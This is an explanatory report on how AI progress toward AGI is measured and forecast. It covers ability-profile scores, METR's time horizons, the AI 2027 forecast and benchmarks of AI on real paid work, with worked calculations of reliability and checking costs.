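But an AI with a poor memory might still do a lot if it can keep notes, as a forgetful person can with a notebook. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it. The same product could score zero for memory without its tools and quite well with them.

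Nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-5's scores in September. One reason may be that people have to assess a model on a long list of tasks because there is no program to run. GPT-5's 57% is almost certainly too low for current models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark related to a reasoning task on which GPT-5 scored zero. But that task is worth only one point, and no comparable result exists for long-term memory.

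### Why 90% can be a long way from AGI

A system that gets full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, long-term memory storage, scores 90%. If a company uses it to look after clients, it can write excellent letters and answer any question about the file in front of it, but by Tuesday it will have forgotten what a client agreed to on Monday. A second system that scores 90% on each ability also scores 90% overall, and might do the job well.

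The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would separate the two systems, giving the first 0% and the second 90%. But it also gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 0%, which hides the progress between them.

Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example, and compare such a system to a person with amnesia. They respond by publishing the profile of ten scores as well as the total. A system with a missing ability also can't count as AGI, however high its average, because their definition requires 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same point, and finds that the tested systems fail this definition because it requires them to match people across the whole profile.

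The average is more misleading when forecasters use a lower threshold. Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, has forecast when a public model will score above 95%. A system that scored zero on avoiding invented facts and full marks on everything else would get 96%, so it would pass that threshold even though nobody could trust its answers.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice. Jolakoski and colleagues combined eight of GPT-5's ability scores into a single number and got 54% of their human baseline. Leaving out the two long-term memory abilities raised the result to 72%.

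### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework (2023) separates how well a system performs from the range of tasks it can do. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. Each level has a narrow and a general version, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. Hendrycks and colleagues' total score mixes performance and range, so a system can gain ten points either by acquiring a new ability or by getting a little better at several.

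The company's 2026 framework lists ten faculties of its own. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, for example by judging how likely an answer is to be wrong. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware.

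The two papers also set the human baseline differently. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly use pass marks, some based on human results. Burnell and colleagues would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The profile would then show what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check the results.

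No real system has a profile yet, partly because there are few good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues describe some hypothetical profiles. A system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real work, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings.

Being above the median on all ten faculties is rarer than being above it on any one. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would manage it (½ multiplied by itself ten times). People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the real share is higher. But even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, it would be only about one person in 11, assuming scores follow a normal distribution.

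A score of 100% under the other definition is even harder to reach. Full marks on the pattern puzzles require a result in the top 10% of people, so nine in ten people would miss 100% because of that item alone. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% describes someone who has mastered every area tested, not a typical graduate. A system could therefore be as capable as most well-educated adults and still not meet their definition of AGI.

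### Giving human tests to machines

A person who can do calculus can almost certainly remember yesterday, so a maths exam gives an employer some evidence about more than maths. The same inference can fail badly for AI, as GPT-5 scored full marks for maths and zero for long-term memory. Reasoning tests strongly predict people's results on other tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues give reasoning no extra weight because they say the link may not hold for AI.

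A test may also measure a different ability from the one it is meant to. For example, AI models' low scores on some visual reasoning puzzles may reflect trouble seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. Khoja and Hiscott tested models on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test that involves working out which shape completes a pattern. They report that models did worse than most people when given the puzzles as images. When given the same puzzles in words, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. An engineer also found that enlarging the visual puzzles in an earlier version of ARC-AGI made models much worse at them, although the logic was the same.

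Results can also depend on the version of the test. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player has to work out a sorting rule from feedback, and the rule then changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for this ability. But *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used an easy version, in which GPT-5 completed six rules and sorted about 83% of the cards correctly. The scoring and the model's settings may also have differed, so both results could be correct.

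This objection rules out reading 57% as an amount of general intelligence, like an IQ, but it is much weaker against using the scores as a checklist. If a job involves remembering instructions for a week, a test of that ability is relevant, however the machine does it.

### Which people and which tasks

The definitions also differ in whom AI has to match. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult, Burnell and colleagues chose adults who finished secondary school, and *Levels of AGI* uses skilled adults. The AI Impacts surveys ask about AI that beats human workers at every task. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" can't define AGI because people differ in education, culture and the tools they have, and there is no standard set of tasks on which to compare them.

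Majumdar argues that calling a system general has no meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure success, and how much time and computation the system may use. Suppose a system succeeds at 99% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones, and needs 95% overall to pass. It would pass in an office where 5% of tasks are unusual, with a success rate of 95.05%, but fail in one where 6% are unusual, because its rate would drop to 94.26%.

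Majumdar proves a more general version of this, in which a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI. The yes-or-no label changes abruptly even though the system's success rate barely moves. In the example, the rate fell by less than one percentage point, and changing 1% of the tasks can't lower the average success rate by more than one point.

That is a good reason to avoid such labels. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise treating generality as all or nothing, and they grade it instead in their 2025 framework for describing AI agents. A graded measure would rate the system as almost equally general in the two offices, which is more accurate than calling it AGI in only one of them. Grading doesn't help as much when every task changes slightly, as with the enlarged puzzles, because the average can then fall sharply.

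### Using the scores in a forecast

The profile is more useful to a forecaster than the total. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. At that pace, a model would gain another 38 points and reach 95% in about 37 months, around September 2028. But the long-term memory score didn't improve at all between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a straight-line projection is little help in predicting when it will.

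Khoja and Hiscott instead went through GPT-5's weaknesses one at a time and asked how large an advance each would need. They expected ordinary research and engineering to fix nearly all of them. The exception was long-term memory, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance of a public model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, he said newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

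A forecaster who works this way also has to judge whether the seven weaknesses Khoja and Hiscott discuss will be solved together. If each had a 90% chance of being solved by some date, independently of the others, the chance of solving all seven would be 48%. If the same general improvement in models solved most of them, the chance of solving all seven would be closer to 90%.

Even a correct forecast of the score wouldn't give a date for automation, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the score isn't meant to. They leave out physical skills. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) starts from the same theory of intelligence but counts sensory and motor skills as part of human generality. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than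 people. This is close to what the AI Impacts surveys call HLMI.

The tests also leave out much of what makes open environments difficult. Employees often have to notice that something needs doing, but in the tests an evaluator sets up each task. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) therefore measures operation in the open world, tool use and coordination with others separately from the ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues add that a system's willingness to take risks affects its safety, and that cognitive tests can't replace trials of the complete job in the place where the system will work.

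In Waymo's closed-lane failures, for example, a good vision test might have revealed that the software didn't always recognise roadworks, but not that it sometimes ranked hazards wrongly. A car that could detect when a situation was beyond its abilities could have stopped and asked for help. Such self-monitoring is part of metacognition, one of the faculties that Burnell and colleagues say still lack good tests.

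## METR's time horizons and the AI 2027 forecast

Hendrycks and colleagues' scores show which abilities an AI system lacks. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, instead measures how long a job a system can complete, using a time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may need much less time, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

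### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three sets:

- SWAA has 66 tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password.
- HCAST provides 97 tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. They include finding facts on Wikipedia and fixing a bug in a physics simulation.
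- RE-Bench has seven machine learning research problems, such as making a training script run faster. METR counts each as eight hours.

METR had skilled people do most of the tasks and recorded how long they took. For the longer tasks, it hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful human attempts. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated it instead. AI agents tried each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

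For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of human time:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8.

### The trend

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

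In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The result depends heavily on the starting year.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 89-day doubling time is based on few models, and the estimate was 109 days with the old tasks. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* accepts that growth has sped up but expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies will by then be spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and will have less room to increase that share quickly.

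The next table gives time horizons for individual models. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January update. The estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the one for Mythos Preview comes from *Misplaced panic over AI progress* by the AI critic Gary Marcus.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
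| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours | Too high to measure reliably |

The intervals widen because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find its limit, and the best models now fail very few. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228 tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*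 (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the original trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a central estimate of mid-2029. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, reaching 167 hours takes about 3.4 more doublings. That would happen in early 2028 at the pace since 2019, summer 2027 at the pace since 2023, and early 2027 at the pace since 2024.

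### How much the required reliability matters

Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR's graph doesn't measure reliable performance at all. Most employers expect a bookkeeper, for example, to get far more than half the accounts right.

A simple model gives an idea of how much a higher bar shortens the horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. A task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success, and one three times as long has 12.5%. To find the horizon for any success rate p, solve for t:

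t = h × log₂(1/p)

For 80% this gives 0.32h, about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99% it gives 0.0145h, or about a seventieth.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a larger drop than the factor of three in Ord's model. At its release, for example, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Ord's model would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. The table applies both approaches to a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, with β set to make the 80% horizon a fifth as long.

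| Required success rate | Constant chance of failure | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |

The 99% row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

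Ord's model also wrongly implies that all tasks of the same length carry the same risk of failure. If they did, an agent with a 50% chance of success would get the same result in all six of its attempts at a task only about 3% of the time. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length is therefore only part of what makes a task hard for AI. For people using GPT-5, trying again doesn't help with tasks it always fails, but the tasks it always passes may be safe to hand over.

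Requiring 99% reliability instead of 50% mostly makes the forecast date later. If the 99% horizon is a seventieth of the 50% horizon, it takes about six doublings to reach the 50% horizon's current length. If it is a two-hundredth, as on METR's type of curve, it takes nearly eight. If 99% horizons double every 131 days, as 50% horizons have since 2023, AI would become 99% reliable at tasks of a given length two to three years after it became 50% reliable. METR expects a similar trend at high reliability because 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, but nobody has measured it.

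### Messier tasks

METR's tasks are much tidier than most work, and their setting is nearly the opposite of an open environment. They come with clear instructions, a program can score them, and one mistake rarely ruins the whole attempt. The agent doesn't have to deal with other people or AI systems, and almost nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether this matters by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both and showed no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. That supports using the trend to predict how fast models will improve, but not how capable they will be on messy tasks. The test covered only the range of messiness in METR's own tasks, all of which a program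 could score.

In a second test, METR compared how AI agents, outside contractors and the staff who maintained the code handled a few real issues from its own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents did about as well as METR's curves predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee, who might do the same work in 10 or 20 minutes.

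METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer, using less detailed data. METR found similar exponential trends across these domains but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single number can indicate when AI is good enough for work in general.

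The November 2026 update added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI tests, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. This is much harder when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

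Data from inside AI companies suggest a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, from 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users to 79% for monitoring training runs.

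Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from such data that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's graph are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the two sets of estimates are based on different people's working times. If contractors take about ten times as long as people who know the code, a gap of three or four times remains, which the messiness of real tasks could plausibly explain. Naam's figure for OpenAI also includes an adjustment he made for ambiguous or impossible requests. Still, an employer who took METR's figure at face value would expect far too much. OpenAI's success rates at least roughly doubled in seven months, so the real horizon is growing, even if Naam is right that it is growing more slowly than METR's.

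### Objections to the measurements

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR has acknowledged most of the first criticism from the start. The sampling problem is more serious for the horizons than for their trend.

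METR counts only successful human attempts, and on the longest tasks people often failed more than half the time. The contractors had a horizon of only about an hour and a half when measured the same way as the models, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR attributes this to its payment scheme, which made it worthwhile to guess or give up early and move on.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons with the uncertainty in human times included. Taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, so leaving them out makes AI look worse. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the trend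 line shifts up or down without changing slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for instance if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best contractors, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check that.

The same proportional increase in task length may also not always bring the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this easier range between early 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and December 2024, when o1 reached a horizon of about 40 minutes. This may explain some of the apparent speed-up since 2023, but it can't explain all of it, because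 the horizon grew eightfold in about a year from o3 to Mythos Preview, well past the easier range, doubling every four months.

The shortage of long tasks is the hardest problem to fix. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Timing enough people on month-long tasks would be slow and very expensive, and the models might improve several times over before the results came in.

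METR has tried a measure that doesn't need a human time for each task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and only the two newest made real progress. The test used a single contest and a rough estimate of human costs, but it measured open-ended research without needing a pass mark.

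### How AI 2027 turned horizons into a date

The best-known forecast based on time horizons is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, is a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, an AI company develops a superhuman coder in March 2027, and automated research then leads to superintelligence within a year.

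The forecast behind AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task done by the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. Using 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, and each copy must finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The definition excludes choosing which experiments to run. The threshold is precise by the standards of AI forecasting, but only the company could check whether an AI meets it.

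The authors estimated the date in two ways. One was to extend METR's trend until the 80% horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder, then allow time for the AI to become cheap and fast. The other began with the date when AI would master RE-Bench and added the time needed to close the gaps between that benchmark and the real job. One of the authors, Eli Lifland, gave these median estimates, assuming progress at the pace of the time:

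| Gap | Months |
|---|---|
| Tasks that take people much longer | 18 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 |
| Specialist skills in AI development | 1.7 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 |
| Anything else | 5.5 |

The medians add up to about three and a half years. AI 2027 predicted that the gaps would close sooner because AI would speed up the research. But these estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and Lifland's range for the first gap alone ran from two months to 12 years.

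The RE-Bench step, at least, was predictable. Epoch AI reports that 421 forecasters surveyed at the start of 2025 gave a median prediction of 1.1 for the top score by the end of the year, where 1 is the human baseline, and that the best model scored 1.13. Forecasters who expected AI to outperform people at everything by 2030 did no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later. They disagreed mostly about what comes after the benchmark, which is the period the gap estimates cover.

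### The dispute over the curve

The extrapolation drew the most criticism because it gave substantial weight to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The 80% horizon was roughly 15 minutes in March 2025, and a horizon of one working month is 9.4 doublings away from that. If every doubling takes four months, AI reaches that horizon after 38 months, in spring 2028. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AI reaches it after 25 months, in spring 2027.

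The shrinking doublings also add up to a finite total of 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. The starting horizon doesn't affect this date. A model that could manage only one-second tasks in March 2025 would also reach an infinite horizon in July 2028 if its next doubling took four months. But the date depends heavily on the percentage by which each doubling shrinks, which nobody had measured. If each doubling takes 5% less time instead of 10%, the infinite horizon arrives after 80 months. METR had also tried a hyperbolic curve, which likewise reaches infinity at a fixed date, and found that a plain exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better.

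There is a reasonable argument for some curve of this kind. A person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, whereas going from one hour to two weeks requires planning, keeping notes and recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a true artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite horizon. If that is possible, a plain exponential must eventually be too slow, though this argument doesn't establish when growth should start to outpace it.

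The AI 2027 forecast has since moved both later and earlier. A new model published in December 2025 put full automation of coding several years later than the original, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In 2026, as AI improved quickly, they moved their dates earlier again. The original 2027 date was their single most likely outcome, and their medians were later, as Todd points out.

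### How the forecasts have fared

In 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its scenario with what had happened and found that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as described, according to Todd, who considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Time horizons grew at a similar fraction of the predicted pace in the first year. In August 2025, a reader of tdo's post noted that the scenario's superexponential line reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against it. Mythos Preview reached about four hours in April 2026, twelve months after the scenario was published. The scenario had predicted about nine months, so progress was 75% as fast as predicted.

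The match has worsened since then. By late 2026 the original curve had reached tasks that take months, while an estimate by Todd that Naam cites puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Naam finds the curve more than 100 times too high compared with real tasks inside AI companies. Part of this gap arises because the curve is nearly vertical by then, so a delay of a few months produces a very large ratio. But the gap also means that the part of the curve that produces the 2027 date has the least support so far.

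Some events have run ahead of the scenario. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that time. METR investigated Anthropic in autumn 2026 and estimated that AI progress there had roughly doubled in speed, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts several months ahead of the scenario. METR thinks AI-assisted research probably caused most of the speedup, but Naam cites two economists who find that higher spending could explain much of it. Anthropic had METR redact some of the key evidence.

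The original forecast put the superhuman coder 23 months after publication. If progress continues at 70% to 90% of the forecast pace, the superhuman coder would arrive between about May 2027 and the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining steps are delayed by the same proportion as the earlier ones. The remaining steps include working without ready feedback, where models did worst in METR's latest tests.

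Forecasters with no stake in the AI 2027 scenario were too cautious about time horizons. Most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached it in April. Todd forecast six hours, which he thinks is on track. Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast at the start of 2026 that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours by December, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, which left ten months for the one doubling needed to reach 24. She conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecast had been too low. She had based it on the long-run trend and raised it slightly in case the faster trend continued.

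## Tests of AI on real paid work

METR's time horizons come mostly from tasks that a program can score. Employers also need to know whether AI's work is good enough to use and whether using AI saves time. Three studies from 2025 tested this more directly. OpenAI asked professionals to compare AI's work with a human expert's. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI gave AI agents whole freelance projects. METR timed software developers working with and without AI. The results seemed hard to reconcile at the time. AI was almost as good as professionals in the OpenAI study, failed nearly every freelance project, and slowed the developers down.

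### GDPval

The best models scored about 85% on OpenAI's GDPval test in May 2026, according to the newsletter Every (2026). The top score in February was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro. Experts preferred its work to a human professional's 60% of the time and rated the two equal 14% of the time.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work, each of which takes a person about seven hours. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote that meets World Health Organization standards. Expert graders compare the AI's version with a human's without knowing which is which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals. OpenAI's models went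 from winning roughly 10% of comparisons to 35% in a year, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

The main weakness is that the tasks are self-contained. The AI gets a clear brief and any files it needs, and never has to find out what a client really wants. Transformer notes that models did worse in occupations that depend on inferring what people leave unsaid or on relationships built over time. The score also doesn't measure how badly the AI loses. A report that loses because of a dull layout counts the same as one that loses because of an invented figure.

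OpenAI has since built a second version from longer, real projects and runs it internally. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### The Remote Labor Index

In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 38 of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index (15.8%) to a professional standard, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent at the index's launch in October 2025 completed six.

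*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The projects cover 23 kinds of work and represent more than 6,000 hours of labour worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the whole project. One brief asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Human evaluators, asked to think like a reasonable client, decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the freelancer's.

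Most of the early failures fell well short of acceptable work. A reader's comment on Epoch AI's *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) attributes 45.6% of them to work below professional standard and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed files.

Better equipment explains some of the improvement since then. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. Agents now get up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticises each draft until it accepts one or the budget runs out. But the model also matters a lot, because GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% and Opus 4.8 only 8.3% with the same kind of setup. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, however, because it costs more for the same amount of text.

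The index's main weakness is its choice of work. Evaluators have to be able to see or hear the result, so the projects are mostly design, video, audio and similar work. Much remote work consists of writing, analysis and meetings, and the index provides little evidence of how well AI does those.

### Why the two scores were so far apart

GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, while its two strongest versions scored 71% and 74% on GDPval. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two benchmarks and shows that the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects specified what the client wanted and that GDPval gave no credit for partly finished work, so neither unclear instructions nor partial credit explains the gap.

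| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Information supplied | Everything the task needs | Everything the task needs |
| Chance to ask questions or get feedback | None | None |
| What counts as success | At least as good as the human version | At least as good as the human version |
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them for the test | Freelancers had done them for clients |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
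| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Length probably explains little of the difference, even though the freelance projects take four times as long and longer work has more steps at which something can go wrong. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on its longer projects than on its shorter ones, so it doesn't calculate time horizons for the agents. Models can't yet transcribe music or playtest a live video game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

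The type of output is a better explanation, because models in early 2026 were much stronger with text than with images, sound or 3D shapes. Their tools widened this gap. The agents ran on Linux, which Photoshop doesn't support, and one setup led them to make videos with a separate model that garbled any lettering. The source of the tasks may also have mattered, because an expert who writes a task for a test can leave out the awkward details of a real commission.

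Making the AI find its own information seems to lower its scores, but the evidence comes from a different benchmark, APEX-Agents. It gives models tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, with the relevant files mixed in among duplicates, unfinished work and documents about other clients. Each task takes a person only about two hours, yet the top score in February 2026 was 30%. The developers also deliberately made the tasks harder for AI, so the messy files may not be the main reason for the low score.

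### METR's trial with software developers

A high score on either benchmark doesn't show that AI saves people time. METR tested whether it does in a randomised trial, and its follow-up suggests that AI now speeds up experienced programmers. METR (2026) can't tell by how much, because many programmers no longer want to work without it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the original trial, in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19% longer when they could use it, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

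The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the extra time taken with AI runs from 2% to 39%. These developers also knew their code very well, so AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer. The result casts more doubt on surveys in which people estimate how much time AI saves them, because even these experienced professionals thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

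The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and they now took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Either result could be due to chance.

Both figures are probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts two of them to one hour each but doesn't help with the rest. AI would save 18 of the 100 hours, but if the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

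Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. And METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some of the people who least wanted to give up AI. Their reluctance is some evidence that AI helps them, but not proof, since the developers in the first trial were also sure that it did.

### The cost of checking

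Even accurate AI can fail to save time if a person has to check everything it produces. Let t be the time a task takes by hand, i the time it takes to instruct the AI, c the time it takes to check the result, and p the chance that the result is right. If the person redoes every wrong result from scratch, the average time with AI is:

time = i + c + (1 − p) × t

Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a report. Instructing the AI takes her 5 minutes, and the AI gets 90% of the reports right, so redoing the others adds an average of 6 minutes per report. If she also spends 15 minutes checking each one, the total is 26 minutes, less than half the original time. But the AI saves her no time if each check takes 49 minutes, which it easily can if she has to trace every figure back to its source.

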